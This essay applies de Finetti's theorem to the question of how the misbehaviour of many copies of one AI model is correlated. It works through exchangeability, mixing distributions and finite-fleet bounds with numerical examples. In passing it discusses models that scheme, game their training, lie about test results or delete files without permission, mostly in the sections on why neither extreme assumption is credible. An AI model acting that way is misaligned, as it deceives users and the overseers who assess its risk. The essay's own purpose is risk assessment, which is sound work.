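# De Finetti's theorem and the treatment of AI model copies as conditionally independent

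## Why it matters how the copies of a model are related

Companies run many copies of the same AI model at once, and anyone who estimates the combined risk from those copies has to decide how misbehaviour in one is related to misbehaviour in the others. De Finetti's theorem, a result in probability theory, offers one way to decide. It applies to interchangeable outcomes, meaning outcomes that can swap places without changing any probability. If the copies are interchangeable, they behave as if they all had the same unknown rate of misbehaviour and each misbehaved independently at that rate.

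### One set of weights, many copies

A trained language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the model predicts text well, and then further until it follows instructions and mostly avoids conduct that the developer wants to rule out. After that, the developer usually leaves them alone. When users complained in 2024 that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that tens of thousands of identical servers were loading one static file and running the same software, and that the file had not changed since launch (comment reposted in Willison 2024).

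A copy is one running instance of a trained model, and a fleet is all the copies of one model whose risk someone is estimating together. Fleets could become very large. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that the computers used to train a powerful future model could later run millions of copies of it, which could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could support between 33 and 171 million agents running at once on frontier models. That total covers every company's models, so any single fleet would be smaller.

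Copies of a model with the same weights differ partly because of their context, which is everything a copy reads, including its instructions, the user's messages, the files it opens and the results its tools return. According to *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution*, a commentary on the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have, different instances have disjoint contexts and no shared memory, and many exist only long enough to finish one subtask, with no information about the larger job.

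The rest of the answer depends on chance. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, and the software around it draws one fragment at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" a probability of 30%, two copies with identical contexts may well start with different words. Their answers may then diverge further, since each draw becomes part of the context for the next.

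An assessor counts misbehaviour by episode. An episode is one complete run of a copy on one task or conversation, and the assessor scores it 1 if the copy misbehaves and 0 if it does not. What counts as misbehaviour depends on the assessment, but it could include lying to a user about test results or deleting files without permission.

### Independence, conditional independence and exchangeability

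Two events are independent when learning about one does not change the probability of the other. Suppose two people in different rooms each toss a coin that everyone knows for certain is fair. Learning that one coin landed heads does not change the probability that the other did. Likewise, after ten heads in a row from a coin that is certainly fair, the chance of heads on the eleventh toss is still one half.

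Suppose a bag holds two coins that look alike. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Somebody draws a coin without knowing which it is and tosses it repeatedly. The chance of heads on the first toss is 50%. If it lands heads, the chance that the coin is the one that favours heads rises to 90%, and the chance of heads on the second toss rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. The first toss has no physical effect on the second, but it changes what the observer knows about the coin, so the tosses are not independent for this observer. They would be independent for somebody who knew which coin it was. Outcomes are conditionally independent when they are independent once some further quantity is known.

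Exchangeability is a weaker idea. Outcomes are exchangeable when their joint probability stays the same however their labels are shuffled. Suppose somebody draws two marbles without replacement from an urn with three red and seven blue. The chance of red and then blue is 3/10 × 7/9, and the chance of blue and then red is 7/10 × 3/9, both equal to 7/30. The draws are exchangeable but not independent, because a red marble on the first draw lowers the chance of red on the second from 3/10 to 2/9. Tosses of the unknown coin from the bag are also exchangeable, although there a head makes another head more likely. A fair coin and a bent coin tossed side by side are not exchangeable if the observer knows which is which, because "the fair one lands heads and the bent one tails" may have a different probability from the reverse.

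An assessor treats the copies in a fleet as exchangeable if renumbering them never changes the probability the assessor gives to any event. For example, "copy 17 misbehaves and copy 402 does not" gets the same probability as "copy 402 misbehaves and copy 17 does not."

### A fleet of 1,000 copies

Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each run one episode, and the average rate of misbehaviour is 1 in 1,000. We can infer little from this average about how the copies will behave as a group.

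Suppose that 1,000 copies are independent, each with a known 1 in 1,000 chance of misbehaving. The chance that they all behave is 0.999^1,000, or about 36.8%. So there is about a 63.2% chance that at least one copy misbehaves, and when that happens, usually only one or two do.

Suppose instead that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that training produced a bad model whose copies all misbehave, and that otherwise no copy does. The chance of any misbehaviour is only 0.1%, but when it happens, all 1,000 copies misbehave at once. The expected number of misbehaving copies is one, the same as if each copy independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of misbehaving.

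Which assumption is more alarming depends on the harm. If a single copy can do the damage alone, for instance by publishing a confidential file, the harm is 632 times as likely under independence as under the all-or-nothing assumption. If the damage requires hundreds of copies to act at the same time, independence makes it practically impossible, while the all-or-nothing assumption still gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance. Independence also leaves a company with plenty of well-behaved copies to notice and report a failure, whereas none are left if all the copies fail together.

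The difference grows with the number of copies. If 33 million copies of one model each ran an episode, with an average misbehaviour rate of one in a million, independence would imply about 33 expected cases, and at least one would almost certainly occur. Under the all-or-nothing assumption, the chance of any misbehaviour would still be one in a million.

### Why neither extreme is credible

An assessor who believed in full independence could never learn anything about the other copies by testing some of them. If the copies are independent and the rate of misbehavior is fixed at 1 in 1,000, then even after fifty copies are tested and all fifty misbehave, the fifty-first still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misbehaving. Any reasonable person would instead conclude that the rate was much higher than they had thought, which means they never knew the rate. The random draws on different servers are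 unrelated, but the copies share the same weights, so any tendency that training left in the weights is present in all of them, and the assessor is uncertain how strong that tendency is.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that because so many people send Claude messages, its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". They recommend that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, and they warn that errors can "be duplicated across conversations". The available measurements also suggest that copies of a model tend to fail together. In an experiment from *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two instances of one model failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions. Both failed on 36.3%, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent, although some of the missions may have been hard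 for any agent.

The mistake can also occur when copies supply the evidence about safety. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a future in which AI agents write the research that people use to judge whether the next model is safe. Agents with the same weights, training data and training pressures are likely to share blind spots, so a judge who counts their papers as independent evidence will be overconfident.

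The all-or-nothing assumption has the opposite defect of making testing too easy. If either every copy misbehaves or none does, a single clean episode proves that the whole fleet is safe, and no developer would release a model on that basis. A defender of the assumption might reply that a bad model would behave well during tests and misbehave only when it had a real opportunity. This is a serious possibility, but it means that the same weights behave differently in different contexts, and the copies in a fleet do not all face the same context.

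There is direct evidence that copies of a model can behave differently. Amodei writes that AI models are known to display different personalities or behaviours under different circumstances, and gives this as a reason why a problem might stay hidden during testing or small-scale use. A web page titled *Claude's Constitution* summarises a test in which Anthropic asked several of its models whether they endorsed its document of the same name. Claude Mythos Preview said yes in all 25 of its responses, but Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed the document in only 48% of its responses, and Haiku 4.5 in 16%. Declining to endorse a document is hardly misbehaviour, but the Sonnet and Haiku results show that identical weights do not guarantee unanimity, although the Mythos Preview result suggests that some fleets may come close to it on some questions.

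Much of the literature on AI risk concerns scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals while it appears to cooperate. Researchers have complained that writers seldom make clear whether "the model is scheming" means that all of its copies scheme or only some of them. A few scheming copies among many equally capable copies that are trying to help are much less dangerous than a fleet in which every copy schemes.

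*Distinguish worst-case analysis from instrumental training-gaming* describes the usual picture of a training-gaming model as monolithic, with a fixed goal that does not depend on context. Its author expects the first real cases to look quite different. In one hypothetical example, a model games its training only when that training would change its current values and the model has information to that effect. Copies of such a model would misbehave in some situations and behave well in others. This is an expectation, not a finding, and it does not rule out that more capable models will be closer to the monolithic picture.

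### The position in between

Most assessors would probably want something between the two extremes, in which the model has some propensity to misbehave that nobody knows exactly, and each copy's outcome is a separate draw at that rate. For example, suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that training left the model with a propensity of 10%, and that otherwise its propensity is zero. The average rate is again 1 in 1,000, but if the propensity is 10%, roughly 100 of the 1,000 copies misbehave.

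| Assumption about the fleet | Expected number misbehaving | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least ten | Chance of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent copies, each at 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 63.2% | about 1 in 9 million | practically zero |
| All or nothing, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of all | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 chance of a 10% propensity, otherwise zero | 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | practically zero |

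A fleet whose copies are partly correlated can be riskier than either an independent fleet or an all-or-nothing one. If ten misbehaving copies are enough to cause serious harm, the partly correlated fleet is ten times as likely to cause it as the all-or-nothing fleet, and far more likely than the independent one. An assessor who calculates the risk for the two extremes and assumes the true risk lies between them could therefore underestimate it.

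*Ensuring safety in mixed deployment*, a post about running several related models side by side, assumes that the models share a hidden yes-or-no fact about whether their common training produces schemers. It also assumes that each model departs from this fact independently with some small probability, and that copies of a single model are perfectly correlated. These are reasonable modelling assumptions, but different ones would give different numbers.

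De Finetti's theorem justifies treating the copies of a model as independent draws around one shared propensity if the copies are exchangeable. Running on the same weights is not enough to justify this, since copies also differ in what they read and what they can do, and some of them communicate. Whether real fleets are exchangeable is partly a mathematical question and partly an empirical one.

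## What de Finetti's theorem proves

Suppose somebody numbers the copies in a fleet and writes x₁ for the outcome of copy 1, x₂ for the outcome of copy 2 and so on, each scored 1 or 0 as before. De Finetti's theorem is about a list of such outcomes that never ends. An endless list is exchangeable if reshuffling any finite part of it leaves every probability unchanged. For any exchangeable list of this kind, there is a probability distribution μ over the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for every n and every pattern of n outcomes,

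P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θ^s (1 − θ)^(n − s) dμ(θ)

where s is the number of ones in the pattern.

The part inside the integral is the chance that n independent copies, each misbehaving with probability θ (the shared propensity), produce exactly that pattern. The integral averages this chance over the possible values of θ, weighted by the mixing distribution μ. For the bag of two coins in the previous section, μ puts half its weight on 0.9 and half on 0.1. The chance of head, head, tail is therefore half of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 plus half of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 4.5%, and tail, head, head has the same chance.

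Conversely, every mixture of this form is exchangeable, because the probability of a pattern depends only on how many ones it has and not on where they are. The mixing distribution μ is also unique (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2023, *De Finetti's theorem and related results for infinite weighted exchangeable sequences*). An assessor who has assigned a probability to every pattern has therefore also fixed a mixing distribution, even without thinking about one. Full independence at 1 in 1,000 corresponds to a μ with all its weight on θ = 0.001. The all-or-nothing assumption corresponds to a weight of 0.001 on θ = 1 and 0.999 on θ = 0.

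The theorem does not specify which μ the assessor should use, and it leaves open whether θ is a real property of the model or only a way of organising the assessor's beliefs.

According to Kerns and Székely (2006), in *Definetti's Theorem for Abstract Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, Jules Haag seems to have been the first to discuss infinite sequences of exchangeable events. Bruno de Finetti arrived at the idea independently and proved the theorem for yes/no outcomes around 1930. In 1937 he extended it to outcomes that can be any real number. Statisticians have often used the theorem to defend the Bayesian practice of starting with a probability distribution over an unknown rate and updating it as data arrive. The theorem implies that someone who judges a sequence exchangeable is already reasoning as if such a distribution existed.

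### Why the theorem holds

The proof in *The de Finetti Representation Theorem* (2023), a set of McGill University lecture notes, relies mostly on counting. Suppose we want the probability of some pattern among the first n outcomes, and we know that the first N outcomes, where N is much larger than n, contain exactly T ones. By exchangeability, every arrangement of those T ones among the N places is equally likely. The first n outcomes therefore behave like n marbles drawn without replacement from an urn that holds T red marbles and N − T blue ones.

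The chance of drawing a particular pattern with s reds is a fraction. Its numerator is the product of s factors counting down from T and n − s factors counting down from N − T, and its denominator is the product of n factors counting down from N. If N is huge and n stays fixed, counting down by a few makes almost no difference, so the fraction is very close to (T/N)^s × (1 − T/N)^(n − s), the chance of the same pattern when each marble goes back into the urn before the next draw. For the urn of three red and seven blue marbles in the previous section, the chance of red and then blue is 0.2333, compared with 0.21 if the first marble went back. For 3,000 red and 7,000 blue, the chance without replacement is 0.21002.

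We do not know T, so we average over its possible values, weighting each by its probability. As N grows, the distribution of the fraction T/N converges to a limit, μ. (The lecture notes use Helly's theorem to show that a limit exists.) The formula for the first n outcomes then follows.

By the law of large numbers, the fraction of ones in an endless exchangeable list converges to a limit, θ. For a fleet, θ is the fraction of copies that would misbehave if the company kept adding copies forever, and μ represents the assessor's uncertainty about that fraction.

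The proof uses exchangeability in the urn step, and it needs an infinite sequence of outcomes only to make the difference between drawing with and without replacement disappear. Kirsch (2018), in *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem*, gives a self-contained proof for readers with less mathematical background. Reservoir's *Exchangeability*, a project in the proof language Lean, contains three different computer-checked proofs.

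### From yes/no outcomes to whole transcripts

A score of 0 or 1 leaves out most of what a copy did. In 1955 Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage proved a much more general version of the theorem, in which each outcome can be almost any kind of object. Lester Dubins and David Freedman showed in 1979 that the theorem fails for some exotic spaces of outcomes, but it holds for transcripts, because a transcript is a finite string of symbols from a finite set, and so all the possible transcripts can be put in a numbered list.

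If the transcripts of an infinite sequence of copies are exchangeable, the shared quantity is a probability distribution over transcripts, Q, rather than a single number. Given Q, each copy's transcript is an independent draw from it. Each scoring rule has its own θ, the total probability that Q gives to transcripts that count as misbehaviour under that rule. These θs need not be independent, because they all depend on the same unknown Q. Catching one copy in a lie about test results could therefore raise the assessor's forecast that other copies will delete files without permission. If the transcripts include the users' messages, Q describes the users as well as the model.

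Exchangeable transcripts always give exchangeable scores, but the reverse is not true. Suppose the odd-numbered copies work in French and the even-numbered ones in English, and the language makes no difference to misbehaviour. The scores may then be exchangeable even though the transcripts are not. An assessor who only needs to count misbehaviour can apply the theorem to the scores alone. Grouped versions of the theorem cover copies that are interchangeable only within each language.

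### Correlation between copies

The mixture formula determines how closely the outcomes of two copies are related. Let m be the average rate of misbehaviour, which is the average of θ under μ. If θ were known, two copies would both misbehave with probability θ², so the overall chance that both misbehave is the average of θ². The covariance is this average minus m², and the average of a squared quantity minus the square of its average is, by definition, its variance. So

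Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) = Var(θ)

Var(θ) is never negative, so copies in an infinite exchangeable fleet cannot be negatively correlated. If they are uncorrelated, Var(θ) is zero, so θ is known exactly and the copies are fully independent.

Dividing by m(1 − m), the variance of a single outcome, gives the pairwise correlation ρ, which lies between 0 and 1. If one copy misbehaves, the chance that another particular copy does rises from m to m + ρ(1 − m), which is slightly more than ρ when misbehaviour is rare. The failure rates in the *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* experiment imply a correlation of about 0.92, though part of it may come from the missions.

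Even a tiny correlation matters in a large fleet. The variance of the number of misbehaving copies among n is

n × m(1 − m) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The first two factors give the variance for independent copies. With 1,000 copies, a correlation of 0.001, which would be very hard to detect by comparing pairs, nearly doubles the variance. A correlation of 0.09 multiplies it by about 91.

Averaging over more copies does not reduce this uncertainty. Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026), in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, split the gap between an observed total and its expected value into one part from the random draws of the individual copies and another from uncertainty about the shared quantity. For the fraction of copies that misbehave, the first part shrinks as the fleet grows, but the variance of the second stays at Var(θ). They apply this split to benchmark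 scores, where the usual error bars treat a model's answers to different questions as independent.

More encouragingly, their analysis also lets an assessor who tests some of the copies bound how far the rate among them is likely to be from the rate in the whole fleet. All the copies share the same θ, so it cancels out of the difference between the two rates. If the assessor tests 1,000 copies chosen from 100,000, the chance that the rates differ by five percentage points or more is at most about 1.3%, whatever μ is. But a margin of five percentage points is far too coarse to be reassuring about misbehaviour that occurs once in 1,000 episodes.

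### The 1,000-copy fleet again

A convenient choice for μ is a beta distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, a and b. Its average is a/(a + b), and it implies a correlation ρ between copies of 1/(a + b + 1). With a = 0.01 and b = 9.99, the average rate is 0.001, as in the previous section, and ρ is 1/11, or about 0.09.

This distribution represents a fairly specific opinion, that the model is probably fine but has a small chance of being quite bad. Under it, the propensity has about a 90% chance of being below one in a million, a 4% chance of being above 1 in 1,000, and a 0.2% chance of being above 10%.

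The chance that all 1,000 copies behave is the average of (1 − θ)^1,000, which for a beta distribution is a product of 1,000 simple fractions:

(9.99/10) × (10.99/11) × (11.99/12) × … × (1,008.99/1,009)

The product is about 0.954, so the chance that at least one copy misbehaves is about 4.6%. The expected number of misbehaving copies is still one, and none misbehave in 95.4% of cases, so an average of about 22 misbehave in the remaining cases. The chance that ten or more misbehave is about 1.9%, compared with 0.1% under the all-or-nothing assumption.

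A beta distribution is simple to update. After n test episodes with s cases of misbehaviour, the forecast for the next copy is (0.01 + s)/(10 + n). If the first copy tested misbehaves, the forecast for the second jumps from 0.1% to 1.01/11, or about 9.2%. If 1,000 episodes are all clean, the forecast falls to 0.01/1,010, or about 0.001%, and the chance that at least one of the next 1,000 copies misbehaves falls from 4.6% to about 0.7%. One case in 1,000 episodes leaves the forecast at 0.1%, but the assessor is now much surer that the propensity is close to 0.1%. The chance that at least one of the next 1,000 copies misbehaves then rises to about 50%. These updates assume that the tested copies are exchangeable with the ones the assessor is forecasting.

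The expected number of misbehaving copies also depends on how the assessor learns of a case. If the assessor knows only that at least one of the 1,000 copies misbehaved, the expected total is about 22. If the assessor picks one copy in advance and it turns out to have misbehaved, about 92 of the other 999 are expected to have misbehaved too. A check on a single copy is much more likely to find misbehaviour in a fleet where misbehaviour is common, so a positive result is stronger evidence of such a fleet than knowing that at least one copy misbehaved.

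| Mixing distribution for 1,000 copies, average rate 1 in 1,000 | Correlation ρ | Chance of at least one | Average number if any | Next copy's rate after one case | Next copy's rate after 1,000 clean episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weight on 0.001 (independent) | 0 | 63.2% | 1.6 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Beta(0.01, 9.99) | 0.091 | 4.6% | 22 | 9.2% | about 0.001% |
| 1 in 100 chance of 10%, otherwise zero | 0.099 | 1.0% | 100 | 10% | practically zero |
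| 1 in 1,000 chance of 100%, otherwise zero (all or nothing) | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 100% | 0% |

The two middle rows have the same average rate and almost the same correlation, yet the chance of at least one misbehaving copy is more than four times as high in one as in the other. To calculate the risk from a whole fleet, an assessor who has measured how often pairs of copies fail together must therefore also know or assume more about μ, particularly how much weight it gives to small propensities. The beta distribution is popular because it makes the arithmetic easy, but that is little reason to believe it describes a real model.

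### When the number of copies is fixed

Real fleets are finite, and the theorem's conclusion can fail for a finite list. Suppose exactly one of two copies will misbehave, and each is equally likely to be the one. This might happen if whichever copy first reaches a protected file deletes it, leaving nothing for the other to delete. The outcomes are exchangeable, since "copy 1 but not copy 2" and "copy 2 but not copy 1" both have probability 1/2. But no mixing distribution gives these probabilities. The chance that both misbehave is zero, so the average of θ² must be zero, which means θ is 0 with certainty. The chance that neither misbehaves is also zero, so the average of (1 − θ)² must be zero, which means θ is 1 with certainty and contradicts the previous result.

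Kerns and Székely proved that the formula holds for any finite exchangeable list if μ may give negative weight to some values. For the two copies, a weight of −1/2 on θ = 0, −1/2 on θ = 1 and 2 on θ = 1/2 gives the right probabilities. The weights add up to one, but probabilities can't be negative, so this μ no longer describes uncertainty about a propensity. They present it as a mathematical technique and use it to prove results about Bayesian learning.

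The two copies in this example have a correlation of −1. The formula for the variance of the total limits how negative the correlation can be, because the variance of a total cannot be below zero. This requires 1 + (n − 1)ρ to be at least zero, so

ρ ≥ −1/(n − 1)

For 1,000 copies, the lowest possible correlation is about −0.001. Although small, this is the correlation in a fleet where exactly one copy always misbehaves and each is equally likely to be that copy. The average rate is again 1 in 1,000, but the chance of at least one incident is 100%, compared with 63.2% for independent copies and much less for positively correlated ones. An assessor who assumed a shared propensity would underestimate this chance but would be right that a mass failure is unlikely.

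A negative correlation rules out a mixture, but a correlation of zero or more does not guarantee one, as the note *Characterising Infinite Exchangeability by Positive Correlation* points out. Suppose that among three copies, either none misbehaves or exactly one of the three possible pairs does, and that these four outcomes are equally likely. Each copy misbehaves half the time, and any two of them are independent, so ρ is zero. In a mixture, this would mean that θ is certainly 1/2 and that all three copies misbehave together one time in eight, but here they never do.

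Vovk (2025), in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences*, measured how much exchangeability and conditional independence can differ for a list of fixed length. Suppose we toss a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times. If the tosses are independent, the chance of exactly 500 heads is at most about 2.52% for any bias, and averaging over possible biases cannot raise it. But an exchangeable list can contain exactly 500 heads every time, since we can shuffle 500 heads and 500 tails into a random order. That probability is about 40 times the 2.52% maximum, and Vovk proved that no event has a larger ratio for 1,000 yes/no outcomes. So if an event has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance for every value of θ, it has at most about a 1 in 250 chance in an exchangeable fleet of 1,000 copies, even if no shared propensity exists. The maximum ratio grows roughly as the square root of the number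 of copies and reaches about 1,250 for a million.

Transcripts can differ far more. In Vovk's example, a list of N outcomes is always some reordering of the numbers from 1 to N. Such a list can be exchangeable, but N independent draws from a single distribution produce a reordering with probability at most N!/N^N, which shrinks exponentially as N grows and is already below 1% at N = 7. If a company randomly gave seven different assignments to seven copies, one each, the transcripts could be exchangeable and yet be very unlike independent draws from a common Q.

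### Small samples from large fleets

These examples lose most of their force if the assessor looks at only a small part of the fleet. In 1977 Diaconis showed that a short stretch of a long exchangeable list of yes/no outcomes is nearly a mixture, with an error that shrinks in proportion to the length of the list. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman then found the best possible rates for this error in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980). If k copies come from an exchangeable fleet of N and each outcome has c possible values, the distance between their joint distribution and the nearest mixture is at most

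2ck/N

The proof uses the urn argument again, but keeps N finite. In *Information-theoretic de Finetti-style theorems*, Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis use the distribution of the fraction of ones in the whole list as the mixing distribution. They recover de Finetti's original theorem by letting the list grow without limit.

For 100 copies out of 100,000 with yes/no outcomes, the bound is 2 × 2 × 100/100,000, or 0.004. The distance is twice the largest difference in the probability of any event, so an assessor who uses the mixture instead of the true distribution will get the probability of any event involving those 100 copies wrong by at most 0.002. When the number of possible outcomes is unlimited, as with transcripts, the bound is k(k − 1)/N, which is 0.099 for the same 100 copies. The error in the probability of any event is then at most 0.0495.

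An error of 0.002 would be harmless for an event with a probability of 30%, but it is twice the 1 in 1,000 rate in the example fleet. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis, 2024) reviews a newer bound on a different measure of distance, which implies that the error for 100 copies out of 100,000 is at most about 0.0005. That is still large compared with the probabilities of the rarest and worst outcomes. Both bounds are worst-case guarantees, so the actual error may be much smaller.

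None of these bounds is useful for the whole fleet. Suppose exactly one copy out of 100,000 misbehaves. The chance that it is among 100 chosen copies is 0.1%, and a mixture with θ = 1 in 100,000 gives almost the same chance, 0.09995%. For all 100,000 copies, the true chance of at least one case is 100%, but the mixture gives 63.2%. A mixture that describes an assessor's tests of 100 copies almost perfectly can therefore still be badly wrong about the fleet.

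### Fleets that can always be enlarged

A finite exchangeable list is extendible if it could be the beginning of an exchangeable list of any length. De Finetti's theorem applies exactly to an extendible fleet, however small. The pair in which exactly one copy misbehaves cannot be extended even to three copies. Every pair among the three would have to contain exactly one misbehaving copy, which is impossible because copies 2 and 3 would both differ from copy 1 and so match each other.

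Fleets of AI models look like good candidates for de Finetti's theorem, because a company can usually start another copy. The assessor's probabilities for the existing copies must be compatible with an exchangeable fleet of every larger size, but the assessor does not have to believe that the company will ever run infinitely many copies. According to Vovk, the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov thought infinite sequences had no place in applications of probability, since nobody ever observes one. Vovk answers that the theorem still applies when the number of observations is not fixed in advance and more could always arrive, provided that all potential observations are exchangeable. A chat service that starts a new copy for each conversation resembles this setting more closely than a team of exactly ten agents does.

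Being able to add copies is not enough, though. In the earlier fleet of 1,000, exactly one copy always misbehaves. If the company added another 1,000 copies and still exactly one misbehaved, each copy's chance of misbehaving would drop from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The new copies would have changed the probabilities for the old ones, which cannot happen when the old copies are the beginning of a longer exchangeable list.

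The assessor can therefore ask whether adding more copies would change what the existing ones are likely to do. It probably would not if every copy works on its own task and never affects the others. It might if the copies compete for a limited number of opportunities to misbehave, if the company assigns them a fixed number of roles, or if the company withdraws the model as soon as it detects the first case of misbehavior. In that last situation, at most one copy ever misbehaves, so any two copies are negatively correlated. An assessor who does not know the order in which the copies ran might still regard them as exchangeable, but a shared propensity could not explain the negative correlation.

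Extendibility to a large finite number is often good enough. If 1,000 copies could be part of an exchangeable fleet of 33 million, the Diaconis–Freedman bound for yes/no outcomes is about 0.00012, and the error in the probability of any event involving those copies is at most half the bound, or about 0.00006.

If a fleet is exchangeable but not extendible, the assessor can still use an urn model. Kerns and Székely note that any finite set of exchangeable events is equivalent to drawing without replacement from an urn whose contents are uncertain. For a fleet of N copies, the assessor assigns a probability to each possible number of misbehaving copies, from 0 to N, and treats all sets of copies of a given size as equally likely to be the misbehaving ones. The assessor must then estimate N + 1 probabilities without a shared parameter θ that relates them.

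## What the shared propensity is

De Finetti's theorem gives every exchangeable and extendible fleet a shared propensity θ, but it is a theorem about the probabilities that an assessor assigns to patterns of outcomes, and its proof uses no facts about weights, servers or training. An assessor who says that a model has a propensity of 0.1% could be making a claim about the model that is true or false whatever anyone thinks, or could be summarizing what they expect to see. De Finetti took the second view.

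### Probability as a judgement

For de Finetti, a probability is one person's degree of belief, which we can measure by asking how the person would bet. Gillies describes the procedure in *The subjective theory*. Mr B names a price for a bet that pays £1 if some event happens, and Ms A then decides whether to buy the bet from him or sell it to him. Since he doesn't know which she will choose, he has no reason to name a price above or below what he thinks the bet is worth. Frank Ramsey and de Finetti independently discovered that Mr B's prices obey the laws of probability if and only if Ms A cannot pick a set of bets that makes him lose whatever happens. Two people with the same evidence may name quite different prices without either making a mistake.

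Treating probabilities as degrees of belief is plausible for horse races. Gillies points out that it is less plausible for a carefully balanced die that has shown each face about equally often, or for a uranium isotope whose chance of decaying within a year can be calculated from a physics textbook. Ramsey accepted that there are two kinds of probability, but de Finetti insisted on one and used exchangeability to explain the die. In his 1935 Paris lectures, published in 1937 and reprinted in English as *Foresight* (1992), he proposed that statisticians talk about exchangeable events instead of independent events with a fixed but unknown probability. An unknown probability makes little sense if probabilities are degrees of belief, because people usually know their own beliefs. Exchangeability requires only judgements about observable events, such as whether "heads, tails, heads" is as likely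 as "tails, heads, heads".

Schwarz (2025), in *De Finetti's Gambit*, gives a further argument for this view. Suppose God turns a dial to set the objective chance that a coin lands heads, and then chooses how each toss lands. Unless the dial is at 0 or 1, every series of tosses is compatible with every setting, so even a coin with a 90% chance of heads could land tails every time. We therefore need a reason to treat a thousand tosses as evidence about the dial. Statisticians assume that, given a chance of θ, the tosses are independent and a rational person believes in heads to degree θ. Someone who treats the dial as a separate fact about the world has to accept these assumptions without explanation. For de Finetti they follow from the theorem, since an assessor with exchangeable beliefs already reasons this way.

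De Finetti's slogan was that probability does not exist, although in a 1974 preface quoted in *Probability Does Not Exist (Part IV)* he allowed that the supposedly objective definitions are useful as auxiliary devices. If the slogan is taken strictly, we cannot say that radium-227 has a half-life. Schwarz offers a gentler version, in which a person's beliefs about outcomes generate beliefs about pairs, each consisting of a series of outcomes and a value of θ. Statements about θ are then true or false of such pairs, and people can be wrong about θ. The claim that a propensity would change if we changed our minds about it is false, as it should be. An assessor who follows Schwarz can talk about a model's propensity as an engineer would, while holding that such talk ultimately expresses expectations about transcripts.

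### Propensity as a property of the model

A person can have degrees of belief and also believe in objective chances. Lewis begins *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* by remarking that subjectivists "need not make war against other conceptions of probability". He accepted both and connected them with a rule he named the Principal Principle. Roughly, if you are certain that the chance of heads is 30% and have no inside information about how the coin landed, you should believe in heads to degree 30%. Physics gives this view some support, since quantum mechanics and statistical mechanics both posit objective probabilities, as Loewer (2004) notes in *David Lewis's Humean Theory of Objective Chance*.

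On this view, θ explains the assessor's exchangeable beliefs. The assessor would have no reason to think "heads, tails, heads" exactly as likely as "tails, heads, heads" unless they thought that each toss had the same chance of heads and that the tosses did not affect one another. If so, the beliefs are only as well founded as that assumption about the coin.

The theorem cannot settle the dispute. In *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*, three followers of de Finetti argue that statistical reasoning works equally well without real chances. One of them agreed in the comments that the theorem doesn't rule out real chances and shows only that we can usually do without them. Barrett and Chen (2025), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Exchangeability, and the Principal Principle*, combine parts of both views. They derive Lewis's rule from exchangeable beliefs together with laws of nature that allow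 only algorithmically random histories, roughly those without any pattern a computer program could exploit.

For someone who believes in real propensities, language models are a better example than coins. In a given context, the probabilities that the software computes for successive fragments of text determine the chance of every whole answer. If the software gives "yes" a probability of 60%, and then gives a 50% probability to ending the answer there, the chance of the one-word answer "yes" is 30%. The chance of any longer answer is a longer product of the same kind. The propensity to misbehave in that context is the sum of these products over every answer that counts as misbehaviour. Nobody could calculate this sum, because there are far too many possible answers, but it has a definite value, so two assessors who disagree about it cannot both be right.

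A follower of de Finetti could reply that the software usually picks each fragment with a pseudo-random number calculated from a starting value. Someone who knew the starting value and the rest of the computation could predict the whole answer, so the 60% is a sensible guide to betting only for people who lack that knowledge and regard the pseudo-random numbers as patternless. Regarding them as patternless looks very much like a judgement of symmetry. But the 60% is still more than an opinion, because everyone who is equally ignorant has the same excellent reason to adopt it.

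Even a definite number may depend on more than the weights. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of coding episodes and never in conversations. If one episode in ten is a coding episode, a randomly chosen episode has a 0.1% chance of misbehaviour. If the company sells more coding subscriptions and the share rises to half, the chance becomes 0.5% with the same weights. When an assessor treats such a mixture of episodes as exchangeable, θ depends on both the weights and how customers use the model.

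### Pólya's urn

An example that the mathematician George Pólya studied in the 1920s shows how little the theorem implies about the process behind the outcomes. An urn starts with one red ball and one white ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Each draw influences the later ones, because a red draw leaves more red balls in the urn.

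The chance that the first draw is red is 1/2. The urn then holds two reds and a white, so the chance of a second red is 2/3. It then holds three reds and a white, so the chance of a white is 1/4. The other two orders of two reds and a white work out as follows:

- red, red, white: 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12
- red, white, red: 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12
- white, red, red: 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12

Any particular series of n draws with s reds has probability s!(n − s)!/(n + 1)!, regardless of the order, so the draws are exchangeable and de Finetti's theorem applies to them.

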